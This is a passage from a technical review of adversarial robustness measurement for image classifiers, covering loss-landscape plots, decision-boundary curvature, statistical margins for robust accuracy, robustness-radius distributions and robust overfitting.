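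### Directions that miss the curvature

Suppose the input Hessian at a CIFAR-10 image has one eigenvalue of 1,000, with eigenvector *u*, and 3,071 eigenvalues of zero. The curvature along a unit direction *d* is $1000\,(u^\top d)^2$. For a random direction, the average of $(u^\top d)^2$ is 1/3072, so the expected curvature is about 0.33. Only about 8% of random directions have a curvature above 1, and fewer than one in 10,000 have one above 5. At a distance of 0.1 from the image, curvature alone would raise the loss by 5 along *u* but by only about 0.0016 on average along a random direction, so a plot along two random directions would look flat.

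The expected curvature along a random direction is the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of dimensions. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) derive this for plots over the weights in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, and the algebra is the same for inputs. Their expected curvature is the trace itself because they don't rescale their random vectors to length one.

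Random plots also hide downward curvature, because the trace adds positive and negative eigenvalues, which partly cancel. In one example, Böttcher and Wheeler made 10,000 random two-dimensional plots of the loss around a saddle point, where it curves upward along 1,000 directions and downward along somewhat fewer. Only about 0.5% of the plots showed a saddle, curving upward in one direction and downward in another. Nearly all the others looked like a minimum.

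They found the same problem in a trained ResNet-56, whose weight Hessian had eigenvalues from −16.4 to 5,007.9. Training had ended at a saddle, which looked like a minimum when plotted along random directions but was visible as a saddle along the eigenvectors of the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In a DenseNet-121, the plot along eigenvectors contained a point, missed by the random plot, where the training loss was less than a tenth of its value at the centre.

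Using the gradient as one axis helps a great deal, though how much depends on the network. With the single eigenvalue of 1,000, the curvature along the gradient is 1,000 times the square of the gradient's alignment with *u*. At the average alignments given earlier, the curvature is 185 for an ordinary network (0.43) and 810 after adversarial fine-tuning (0.90). So if both networks had the same top eigenvalue, the plot would show less than a quarter as much curvature along the gradient for the ordinary one.

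A gradient plot can also miss an adversarial perturbation that is well within the budget. The axis along the gradient's sign ends at the FGSM example. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their ordinary network at 4/255, FGSM failed but PGD succeeded on at least 37.8% of the test images. For those images, this axis would end at a correctly classified point. Gradient masking makes this worse because it can produce smooth plots for networks that are easy to attack.

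### Loss plots that go blank

The loss can stay nearly constant over a large region while the logits change a lot. Yu and colleagues explain this with a ten-class example in which nine logits equal 1 and the true class's logit rises from 0 to 9. The table gives the logit margin and cross-entropy loss for some of these values.

| Logit margin | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| −1 | 3.24 |
| 0 | 2.30 |
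| 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.003 |

The loss falls by 2.44 as the margin rises from −1 to 2, but by less than 0.02 as it rises from 6 to 8. On a plot whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 3, the surface looks flat wherever the margin is above 5. Two images with margins of 6 and 60 would be indistinguishable on such a plot, though the second might be much further from the decision boundary.

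Multiplying all the logits by ten has a similar effect. The predictions and the decision boundary stay the same, but a margin of 1 becomes 10 and the loss in the example falls from 1.46 to 0.0004. The loss plot becomes flat on the correctly classified side and rises suddenly near the boundary. The margin plot doesn't flatten in this way, but its slopes become ten times as steep. Only its zero contour is unaffected, so that is the safest feature to compare across networks.

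A smaller disadvantage of the margin is that its surface has a crease wherever the second-highest class changes, even if every logit is smooth. Anyone who sees a ridge in the plot should check the predicted classes on both sides before interpreting it as curvature.

### Scales and chosen images

Plotting software normally scales the vertical axis to fit the data. If the loss is $\tfrac12\nu t^2$ along an axis that runs to *t* = 0.2, it rises by 0.02 for ν = 1 and by 2 for ν = 100, but the two plots look identical except for the numbers on the vertical axis. The horizontal scale can also mislead, because a curvature of 100 plotted over a tenth of the distance has the same shape and height as a curvature of 1 plotted over the full distance.

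The choice of image can matter even more. The ordinary Swin network's Hessian norms on ImageNet were so spread out that, if their logarithms followed a normal distribution, the 95th percentile would be about 1,200 times the 5th. A researcher could find both a smooth landscape and a jagged one in the same network by looking at about twenty images. Researchers might choose an unrepresentative image in good faith, because an extreme case usually illustrates a point most clearly.

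Choosing the images at random removes the bias, but a small sample can still be unrepresentative. With three random images, there is a 73% chance that none comes from the tenth of the dataset where the loss is most sharply curved.

### Averaging surfaces

One remedy would be to average many surfaces, since Böttcher and Wheeler show that averaging curvature over random directions at one point estimates the Hessian trace. They fit a parabola to the loss along each random line and average the curvatures. This is about as accurate as using random probes with Hessian-vector products, but needs no derivatives. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that keeping the averages close to their expected values in its examples takes between 1,000 and 10,000 random projections. It also advises against using flatness in a random projection to measure how well a network generalises.

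The order of averaging and calculating curvatures also matters. For a saddle with equally many upward and downward directions, Böttcher and Wheeler still found a saddle when they calculated each plot's two curvatures and then averaged them, but a flat surface when they averaged the plots' Hessians first.

If all the images move along one direction, an average over images shows only the effect of a shared perturbation, the same limitation a mean Hessian has. If each image moves along the sign of its own gradient, the average height at ε is the mean loss under FGSM. This is a valid measurement for the dataset, but it doesn't measure robustness to stronger attacks.

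In addition to medians, Jetley and colleagues plotted a class's score for many random CIFAR-10 images along a direction in which the decision boundary was strongly curved, with one curve per image. The curves had nearly the same shape but were shifted up or down from image to image. A plot of one image therefore describes most of the others fairly well along these shared directions. This result doesn't extend to directions that an attack finds separately for each image.

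### Cross-sections through the nearest boundary

Paiton and colleagues choose the directions by searching for the decision boundary. For each image they look for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50. Each search minimises

$$\frac{1}{\ell(x+\delta)}+\kappa\|\delta\|$$

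over perturbations δ that cause a misclassification, are perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and keep every pixel value in the valid range. The constant κ sets the weight given to short perturbations. Because the optimiser can miss a shorter solution, the distances are upper limits on the true ones.

They measured distances for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. Their results for one ordinary and one adversarially trained network give the following counts of images whose predictions did not change under a perturbation of the stated Euclidean length.

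| Length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

For the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.5 was enough to reach the decision boundary in each of ten perpendicular directions at every image. A plot with a single attack direction doesn't show whether the boundary is close only in that direction or in dozens of others too.

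The boundary could still be far away between these directions, so Paiton and colleagues searched for it along 100 random directions inside each subspace. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly, but more and more slowly, as they added dimensions. They conclude that adversarial examples don't lie in isolated pockets or behind thin spikes of the boundary. They excluded directions in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range, which made up as much as 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one.

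Their two-dimensional plots are cross-sections through these subspaces. One axis is an adversarial direction. The other is the direction to the farthest boundary point in the sample, minus its component along the first axis. This makes the axes perpendicular, so distances in the plot are Euclidean distances between images. For each image, Paiton and colleagues chose the subspace in which the boundary extended farthest between the axes, relative to its distance along them. They print that ratio in the corner so readers can tell how unusual the plot is.

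Paiton and colleagues contrast this with projections, which can send different images to the same point and distort the distances between them. They count Yu and colleagues' 2018 plots as projections. That seems too harsh, because the formula for *V* evaluates real images on a plane, so those plots are also cross-sections. They distort distances only to the extent that the two directions aren't perpendicular or differ in length. A random sign vector and the sign of a gradient have the same length and are almost perpendicular in 3,072 dimensions, so the distortion there is small.

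### How sharply the boundary bends

The boundary's curvature can be measured using *F*, the true class's logit minus a competing class's. The boundary between the two classes is the set where *F* = 0, and the gradient of *F* is perpendicular to it. The shape operator is the matrix that gives the rate at which this perpendicular turns as a point moves along the boundary in any direction. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and a CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 of them. A principal curvature of 0.5 means that the boundary bends like a circle with a radius of 2. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, a principal curvature is positive if the boundary bows towards the image.

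They compute the shape operator by treating one input coordinate on the boundary as a function *h* of all the others:

$$s=-\frac{(I+\nabla h\,\nabla h^\top)^{-1}H_h}{\sqrt{1+\|\nabla h\|^2}},$$

where $H_h$ is the Hessian of *h*. For the curvature within a smaller subspace they use $PsP^\top$, where the rows of *P* are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. The networks have smooth ELU activations, since the second derivatives have to exist.

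The curvature measurements cover 50 of the 100 images, with ten adversarial directions each. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary was flatter between two test images than between a test image and its adversarial example. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, and more so close to the images.

The curvatures were much larger within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones, and the gap between the ordinary and the adversarially trained network was wider. So a researcher who compared the two networks along random directions would underestimate the effect of adversarial training. This result concerns the curvature of the decision boundary, but it matches the calculation for the loss, with its single eigenvalue of 1,000.

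In the ordinary network, the mean principal curvature of the boundary near the images tended to be negative, so on average the boundary curved away from them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier found that the boundary bends towards images along a few shared directions. The two findings are compatible because a few positive curvatures have little effect on a mean of 3,071 values.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurement on a much larger network, a WideResNet-70, with ten images and eight directions per image, and got similar results. Training method made more difference than architecture. They trained each CIFAR-10 network only once. On MNIST, they trained each type of network with five random seeds, and the distances to the boundary varied less between seeds than between images.

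### Which earlier curvature estimates were wrong

Paiton and colleagues argue that several earlier formulas for boundary curvature are incorrect. Most of these have the form

$$\frac{P H_F P}{\|\nabla F\|},\qquad P=I-nn^\top,$$

with $H_F$ the Hessian of *F* and *n* the direction perpendicular to the boundary. They tested two versions on spheres, where every principal curvature is one divided by the radius.

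The version in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis uses the gradient for *n* without rescaling it to length one. On a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where the true curvature is 0.1, its average error was about 150,000, so the correction is justified. It is also justified for *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), for which Paiton and colleagues list a formula that doesn't divide by $\|\nabla F\|$. Without that division, multiplying the logits by ten multiplies the computed curvature by ten, although the boundary hasn't moved.

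The other version they tested, from Poole and colleagues (2016), rescales *n* properly, and the case against it is weaker. Its average error for a radius of 1 was 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.2 in five and 0.1 in ten. These are exactly the errors we would get if all the principal curvatures were right but the matrix had one extra eigenvalue of zero, which it does because *P* removes the direction *n*. If we drop that eigenvalue, the formula is the standard one for a surface of this kind and gives the correct curvatures.

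Paiton and colleagues' own derivation contains a slip that matters to anyone who implements it from the text. Writing subscripts for derivatives and *m* for the coordinate that *h* replaces, the second derivatives of *h* should be

$$h_{ij}=-\frac{1}{F_m}\big(F_{ij}+F_{im}h_j+F_{jm}h_i+F_{mm}h_ih_j\big),$$

but the printed version has $F_{jm}$ in place of $F_{im}$. The sphere test can't detect this, because a sphere's mixed derivatives are all zero. The published code may well be correct. Rotating the coordinates so that the last one points along the gradient avoids the issue, since $h_i$ and $h_j$ are then zero.

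None of this affects the bounds on the robustness radius, which use the curvature of the loss. Paiton and colleagues' table of earlier formulas does include the work that introduced those bounds.

### Connecting plots to dataset figures

A plot is most informative when the reader can see where its image falls in the whole dataset. The following procedure shows this when comparing two networks.

1. **Draw the sample first.** Pick perhaps 1,000 test images at random from those that both networks classify correctly, before looking at any plots, and state the random seed.
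2. **Measure every image.** Compute the top eigenvalue, the slope and the loss margin at each one, with the same settings for both networks.
3. **Plot images at stated quantiles**, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of curvature. Choose one set by the first network's ranking and another by the second's, and plot both sets for both networks.
4. **Use the gradient and the top eigenvector as directions.** Power iteration has already produced the eigenvector. Subtract its component along the gradient and rescale the rest to length one, so that the axes are perpendicular.
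5. **Keep the axes the same in every plot**, including the vertical one, and centre the grid on the image. Add the contour where the logit margin is zero.
6. **Print the numbers beside the plot:** the image's curvature, slope and loss margin, its percentile in each network, and the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation found.

The third step needs two sets of images because ranking images by only one network's curvature favours the other network. Images at the first network's 90th percentile are chosen because their curvature is unusually high for that network. Unless the two networks' curvatures are perfectly correlated, the same images will tend to be closer to average for the second network, so it will look smoother even if the two distributions are identical.

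If the surfaces' vertical ranges differ so much that some are invisible on common axes, a logarithmic axis or a second, enlarged copy of the plot works better than a separate scale for each surface.

A centred plot also lets the reader check the printed curvature. Suppose the loss is 0.19 at the image, 0.34 at a distance of 0.1 along the top eigenvector, and 0.14 at the same distance in the opposite direction. The curvature along that line is (0.34 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.19)/0.1² = 10. If the caption gives a top eigenvalue of 100, either the loss is far from quadratic at that distance or one of the two calculations is wrong. A grid that starts at the image and extends in only one direction doesn't allow this check.

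## Whether robustness on a few inputs holds for the dataset

Researchers usually test robustness on a sample of images, because attacking a network or proving it robust takes a lot of computing time. They may conclude from the results that the network is robust on most images in a dataset, on all of them, or on images nobody has tested. A network can meet one of these standards and fail another, and each needs different evidence.

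### Most inputs, every input and unseen inputs

Robust accuracy is an average over examples, but Walter and colleagues call a network robust on a dataset only if it is robust at every example. A network with 99.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images fails on ten of them, so it isn't robust on the dataset. The largest radius at which a network meets the definition is the smallest robustness radius of any image in the set. Adding images can lower this radius but never raise it, so a network may be robust on 100 images but not on all 10,000.

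The definition requires the prediction to stay the same, whether or not it is right. A network that gave every image the same label would be robust on every dataset at every radius. Walter and colleagues also define a version based on the loss, which requires that no perturbation up to a given length raise the loss at any example by more than a fixed tolerance. This version is stricter for confident predictions. If the loss at an image rises from 0.001 to 0.3, the increase exceeds a tolerance of 0.2, although the network still predicts the true class with a probability of 0.74.

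A claim about unseen images also requires that the tested images be a random sample from the same source as the unseen ones, and that nobody used the tested images to choose the network. Even then, testing can only put an upper bound on the share of unseen images on which the network fails, not show that it never fails.

### Sample size for robust accuracy

Each tested image either passes or fails, so the number of passes follows a binomial distribution. If a share *p* of *n* random images pass, the 95% margin of error is about

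$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is widest when half of the images pass. If all of them pass, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong, so a lower bound is more useful. If a share $q$ of the dataset would pass, ten random images all pass with probability $q^{10}$. This probability is 5% at $q = 0.74$, so ten passes out of ten show only that at least 74% of the dataset would pass, with 95% confidence.

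| Images tested | Margin at 50% robust accuracy | Lower bound if every image passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 74% |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 99.97% |

The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 98 passes out of 100, it gives a range of 95.3% to 100.7%, while an exact binomial calculation gives 93.0% to 99.8%.

The one-point margin for 10,000 images applies to further images from the same source. Testing the entire CIFAR-10 test set leaves no sampling error for that set.

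None of these margins account for the error a weak attack introduces. In 2019, Yu and colleagues tested a publicly released, adversarially trained ImageNet network with perturbations of up to 16/255. Its robust accuracy was 45.7% under 30-step PGD but 12.5% under a 30-step version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the logits instead of the cross-entropy loss. Testing more images with PGD would have narrowed the margin around 45.7% without revealing that this figure was 33 points too high.

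### Comparing two networks on the same inputs

Suppose network A is robust at 520 of 1,000 images and network B at 490. If each network were tested on its own random sample, the 95% margin of error for the three-point difference would be 4.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

If both networks face the same 1,000 images, only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Let *b* be the number of images at which only A is robust, and *c* the number at which only B is. The difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its 95% margin is about

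$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With *b* = 50 and *c* = 20, the margin is 1.6 points, so A's advantage is probably between 1.4 and 4.6 points. McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the networks were equally robust, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would be below 0.001.

The gain from pairing depends on how often the networks fail on the same images. If their failures were unrelated, the same two totals would give *b* and *c* of about 265 and 235, and the margin would again be 4.4 points.

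If a paper reports only the two totals, readers can't calculate the paired margin. They also need *b* and *c*, or the result for each image.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much robustness depends on the random seed. They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. They tested each network on the first 100 test images with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no adversarial perturbation exists within a given budget. The certified robust accuracy is the share of images for which the verifier succeeds. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, because the verifier can run out of time (here, five minutes) on an image that is in fact robust. Attacks give an upper limit.

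The ten MNIST networks had almost the same ordinary accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. A 100-image test has a standard error of about 5 points, so the choice of images can't explain this spread.

The difference between networks is so large partly because of the choice of budget. The average certified robust accuracy fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A network whose radii were all 0.001 (about 14%) larger than average would therefore score about 30 points higher. Reporting the median radius as well would make such networks look much more alike.

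Le and Cao then split the 100 images into halves to see whether a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6% at every budget, but on the Mars images it ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%. They conclude that a network with a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new images.

I think the Mars result has a simpler explanation, which is that 50 images are too few to rank networks that differ so little. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of *r* between two halves means that a share $2r/(1+r)$ of the variance in the full results comes from lasting differences between the networks. For *r* = 0.311 this is 47%. The standard deviation at that budget was 5.9 points, so the lasting differences had a standard deviation of about 4 points, slightly less than the standard error of a 100-image test. The correlation is also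 very uncertain because it comes from only ten networks, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79. Testing more images would help on Mars but would hardly change the ranking on MNIST, where nearly all the spread comes from the networks.

Comparing two training methods to within 5 points takes about 11 networks per method if the standard deviation between seeds is 6 points, and about 260 if it is 28.9 points. Le and Cao compare their spreads with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points and come without confidence intervals. This comparison is a good reason to ask for intervals, but it doesn't establish that the gains were due to chance, since the spread can be much smaller for other networks and budgets. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*,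 trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially several times, and the robust accuracy of their best checkpoints under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of only 0.34 points.

### A score based on changes in the prediction

Robust accuracy reduces each image to a pass or a fail. Yu and colleagues proposed a score that instead measures how far an attacker can shift the network's output probabilities. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

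$$D_{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same. The score at an image *x* is

$$\psi(x)=\frac{1}{\max_{\delta} D_{KL}\big(P(x),\,P(x+\delta)\big)},$$

where δ ranges over the perturbations within the budget. A high score means that no perturbation changes the output much. Yu and colleagues search for the maximum by gradient ascent, so an unsuccessful search makes a network look more robust than it is.

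If the score used softmax probabilities, multiplying all the logits by a constant would change the score but not the predictions. Yu and colleagues therefore divide the logits by the largest absolute value among them, add 1, and divide each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, then 2, 1.5 and 1, then probabilities of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. If the worst perturbation swaps the first two logits, the predicted class changes, the divergence is 0.032 and the score is about 31, compared with 2.4 for softmax probabilities.

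Multiplying the weights and biases of a small CIFAR-10 network's last layer by 100 raised the score from 58.3 to 59.5, while a version of the score that uses softmax probabilities fell from 0.96 to 0.012.

The score generally rose with robust accuracy. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, it was 67.9 after ordinary training, 77.8 with a gradient penalty and 162.7 after adversarial training. Accuracy under 30-step PGD was 0.0%, 18.7% and 44.3% respectively. The score was also low for defensive distillation, a defence that only appeared to work, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities. The small CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 72.3% accuracy under PGD but 0.0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its score was 60.5, close to the undefended network's 58.3.

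To find out how many images the score needs, Yu and colleagues computed it for batches of 100 to 1,000 images. The scores varied less between batches as the batches grew, and with 1,000 images the deviation was below 10% on MNIST and below 5% on CIFAR-10. If the deviation shrinks with the square root of the batch size, as it does for ordinary averages, a 5% deviation at 1,000 images corresponds to about 16% at 100 and 50% at ten. The gradient penalty raised the ResNet-18 score by only 15%, so we couldn't reliably detect that improvement by comparing separate batches of 100 images, though we could easily detect the effect of adversarial training, which more than doubled the score.

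Yu and colleagues count this convergence as an advantage over measuring robust accuracy on the whole test set. But robust accuracy also converges. When it is 50%, its standard error with 1,000 images is 1.6 points, or about 3% of its value, so their figures don't show that the score needs fewer images.

Averaging reciprocals has the drawback that the most stable images can dominate the mean. If the largest divergences at two images are 0.1 and 0.001, their scores are 10 and 1,000, and the mean of 505 comes almost entirely from the more stable image. Taking the reciprocal of the mean divergence instead gives about 20, which depends mostly on the more vulnerable image.

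Yu and colleagues report scores of 67.9 and 110.9 for an undefended ResNet-18 in two experiments. The difference is far larger than the deviation between batches of 1,000 images. If the two scores come from separately trained networks, the choice of network affected the score much more than the choice of images did.

### The distribution of robustness radii

The robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that are correctly classified and have a robustness radius above ε, so measuring the radius at every image gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured these radii in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. They used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any that a network misclassified.

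For each image, they ran a verifier at different ℓ∞ budgets on a grid from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. An image proved robust at one budget is also robust at all smaller ones, and an image with an adversarial example at one budget is not robust at any larger one. A binary search can therefore find the radius to within one grid step without trying all 200 budgets. Running two budgets at a time, the search took about 12 verifier runs and three and a half hours of processor time per image. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) speeds up such searches by an average factor of 1.3. It starts from larger budgets and records conflicts, which are combinations of conditions the verifier has ruled out. It can reuse these conflicts at smaller budgets because the smaller region lies inside the larger one.

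The radii confirmed that the ranking of two networks by robust accuracy can depend on the budget. On the training images, the network labelled net had a robust accuracy of 100% at a budget of 0.012, and the one labelled relu_4_1024 had 93%. At a budget of 0.04, net had 49% and relu_4_1024 had 66%.

For the same test images, the rank correlation between two networks' radii averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. On training images, the average was 0.55. An image that is hard to attack on one network is thus often hard to attack on another, but for some pairs of networks the correlation is too weak for a paired comparison on the same images to help much.

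Bosman, Berger and colleagues found no significant difference between the radii on training and test images for any of the 12 networks, and suggested that training images are enough to assess a network's robustness. Their samples were too small to support this. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. With 100 images in each sample, the gap must be at least about 19 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. The test could therefore miss the difference if a network's robust accuracy at some budget were 60% on training images and 45% on test images.

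In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues tested three of these networks on larger samples of 1,000 training and 1,000 test images, which reduces the gap needed for significance to about 6 points. The training and test radii differed significantly for the network labelled net, but not for the other two. Both studies leave out misclassified images, so neither comparison reflects the fact that a network misclassifies more test images than training images.

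### What shape the distribution has

Knowing the shape of the distribution of radii would let researchers estimate how many images have very small radii without finding them. Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that for 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius is normally distributed. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) had reported that approximate radii at 100 valid inputs passed a test for a normal distribution on 25 networks and failed it on nine.

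The difference between a log-normal and a normal distribution matters most for small radii. Suppose the radii are log-normal with a median of 0.05, and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then only 0.2% of images have a radius below 0.012, compared with 7% under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the radii. The two cumulative distributions differ by at most about 10 percentage points, but a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 100 images rejects a distribution only if the sample differs from it by about 14 points. Passing the test therefore isn't enough to justify using a distribution to estimate the smallest radii.

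For most of the adversarially trained networks in the 2025 study, the radii didn't follow a log-normal distribution. For CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, the verifier often ran out of time or memory, which left the radii uncertain. So the log-normal shape is least reliable for larger and more robust networks, where measuring every radius is also hardest.

### Differences between classes

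An overall robust accuracy of 50% can mean 50% in every class, or 80% in half of the classes and 20% in the others. Bosman, Münz and colleagues looked for such differences with 100 random images of each digit from the MNIST training set and 100 from the test set. They cite Benz and colleagues, who found that classes can differ in robustness even if the training set has the same number of images of each. Benz and colleagues used a single budget, whereas measuring the radii lets one compare classes at all budgets.

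The radii differed significantly between digits, on both training and test images. They also differed between networks for the same digit, and for 2s and 6s the distributions differed significantly between all three networks. For 6s in particular, the images that were easy to attack on one network were often not easy to attack on another. A class that is robust in one network may therefore be vulnerable in another with similar overall accuracy.

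Some mistakes are also easier to cause than others. For images of the digit 9, Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured the largest perturbation budget at which a verifier could rule out each specific wrong answer. The distributions of these budgets differed significantly for most of the wrong answers. This matters when some mistakes are worse than others, such as reading a motorway speed limit sign as a stop sign.

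A random sample will usually show a gap between the best and worst classes even if all classes are equally robust. With ten classes, 100 images per class and a true robust accuracy of 50% in each, the highest and lowest measured accuracies will differ by about 15 points on average. With 1,000 images per class, the expected gap is about 5 points. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images per class, so a class-by-class comparison needs the whole set to reach that precision.

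Splitting by class also reduced the chance of finding differences between training and test images. For the network net, the difference was significant over all 1,000 images but in only one of the ten classes. For another network, it was significant in four classes but not over all the images. If there were no real differences, four or more significant results out of ten would occur about once in a thousand cases.

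If a network is more robust on some classes than others, its robust accuracy on future images can change with the mix of classes, even if the images within each class stay the same. If two equally common classes have robust accuracies of 80% and 20%, overall robust accuracy is 50%. It falls to 32% if the weaker class later makes up 80% of the images. The sampling margins above don't account for this change because they apply only if the mix of classes stays the same.

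### Slope and curvature on training and test images

The loss can have a very different shape around training images than around test images. Srinivas and colleagues measured this for ResNet-18 networks trained in several ways, dividing the difference between the test and training averages by one of the two.

| Training | Gradient length | Spectral norm of Hessian | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
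| Ordinary | 11.75 | 12.28 | 0.025 |
| Gradient penalty | 11.33 | 11.22 | 0.017 |
| Low-curvature layers | 19.99 | 11.33 | 0.129 |
| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 21.82 | 10.43 | 0.146 |

Their printed formula divides the difference by the test average:

$$\left|\frac{g_{\text{test}}-g_{\text{train}}}{g_{\text{test}}}\right|.$$

This formula can't have produced the values in the table. Srinivas and colleagues state that the gradients and Hessians were more than ten times as large on test images. When the test average is larger, the formula always gives a value below 1. Dividing by the training average instead fits both their description and the table's values. A value of 11.75 then means that the average gradient was 12.75 times as long on test images as on training images.

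Normalised curvature differed between training and test images by only 2.5% for the ordinary network and by at most 15% for the others, and Srinivas and colleagues suggest that it may be a stable property of a network. But these small differences, shown in the table, apply only to the mean of the ratios for individual images. With the low-curvature layers, the average gradient was 21 times as long on test images as on training images, and the average Hessian norm was 12 times as large. Dividing the average Hessian norm by the average gradient length therefore gives a normalised curvature that is 41% lower on test images, or 50% lower when the gradient penalty is added.

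A linear two-class model can explain why the gradient and the Hessian change so much more than their ratio. Let *p* be the probability the model gives the true class. If the weights have length 1, the loss has a slope of 1 − *p* and a curvature of *p*(1 − *p*), so their ratio, the normalised curvature, is *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.99 at a training image and 0.87 at a test image. The slope is then 13 times as large at the test image and the curvature 11 times as large, but the normalised curvature is only 12% lower. The test image is also less than half as far from the decision boundary, at a distance of 1.9 compared with 4.6.

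Overconfidence on training images could therefore produce the pattern in the table without any change in the shape of the logits. Misclassified test images would strengthen the pattern, because their gradients are especially large. But the test image in the example is less than half as far from the decision boundary as the training image, so a stable normalised curvature doesn't mean robustness carries over to test images.

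### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on the training images usually keeps rising, but on test images it can peak and then fall. This is called robust overfitting, and the fall often starts when training first switches to smaller steps. In one of Li and Spratling's CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.5% at the best checkpoint to 40.4% at the end of training. Ordinary test accuracy hardly changed, from 83.4% to 83.6%, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the drop.

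Li and Spratling tracked the slope and curvature of the loss on both training and test images during training. They measured slope by the ℓ₁ norm of the input gradient, and curvature by the sum of the absolute values of the 20 largest eigenvalues of the input Hessian. They averaged the curvature over 2,000 images, and in repeated random draws this average stayed within about 10% of the average over 10,000. After the first reduction in step size, the gradients on training and test images diverged, and so did the increases in loss under attack. The same happened in ordinary training, where the network has no robust accuracy to lose.

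They propose two causes. One is that adversarial training also minimises the loss on unperturbed images. To test this, they subtracted part of that loss from the training objective, and the gap between the adversarial losses on training and test images shrank as they subtracted more. The gap also shrank when they added a gradient penalty to ordinary training. They say they haven't explained why minimising the loss on unperturbed images would widen the gap.

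The other proposed cause is that the attacks used in training gradually weaken. Li and Spratling measured an attack's effectiveness as the rise in loss it caused, divided by the rise caused by a 50-step PGD attack. Effectiveness fell during training as curvature rose, probably because gradients are a poorer guide on a sharply curved surface. Adversarial training indirectly limits slope and curvature, and weaker attacks limit them less, which would allow curvature to rise further. In a separate experiment, Li and Spratling deliberately weakened the perturbations by shrinking them or reversing some of their signs. After one more epoch, the networks trained on weaker perturbations had higher curvature. This supports the idea that weak attacks raise curvature, and the tests of FGSM and PGD on networks with different curvatures support the idea that high curvature also weakens attacks.

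If rising curvature were the main cause of robust overfitting, methods that lower it should prevent the fall in robust accuracy. The table compares five versions of adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack. The curvature is the sum described above, measured on test images at the end of training.

| Added to adversarial training | Best robust accuracy | At the end | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
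| Nothing | 46.5% | 40.4% | 0.117 |
| Penalty on changes in gradient direction | 45.0% | 39.0% | 0.063 |
| Curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 46.2% | 42.4% | 0.020 |
| Learning from two other networks, plus weight averaging | 49.6% | 49.3% | 0.042 |
| Li and Spratling's penalty on logit changes, plus weight averaging | 50.6% | 49.7% | 0.018 |

All four additions lowered the curvature by 46% or more, but their effects on overfitting differed widely. Robust accuracy fell by about 6 points with the penalty on gradient direction, as it did without any addition. Learning from two other networks reduced the fall to 0.3 points, with a curvature of 0.042. The curvature penalty produced a network with less than half that curvature, but its robust accuracy still fell by nearly 4 points.

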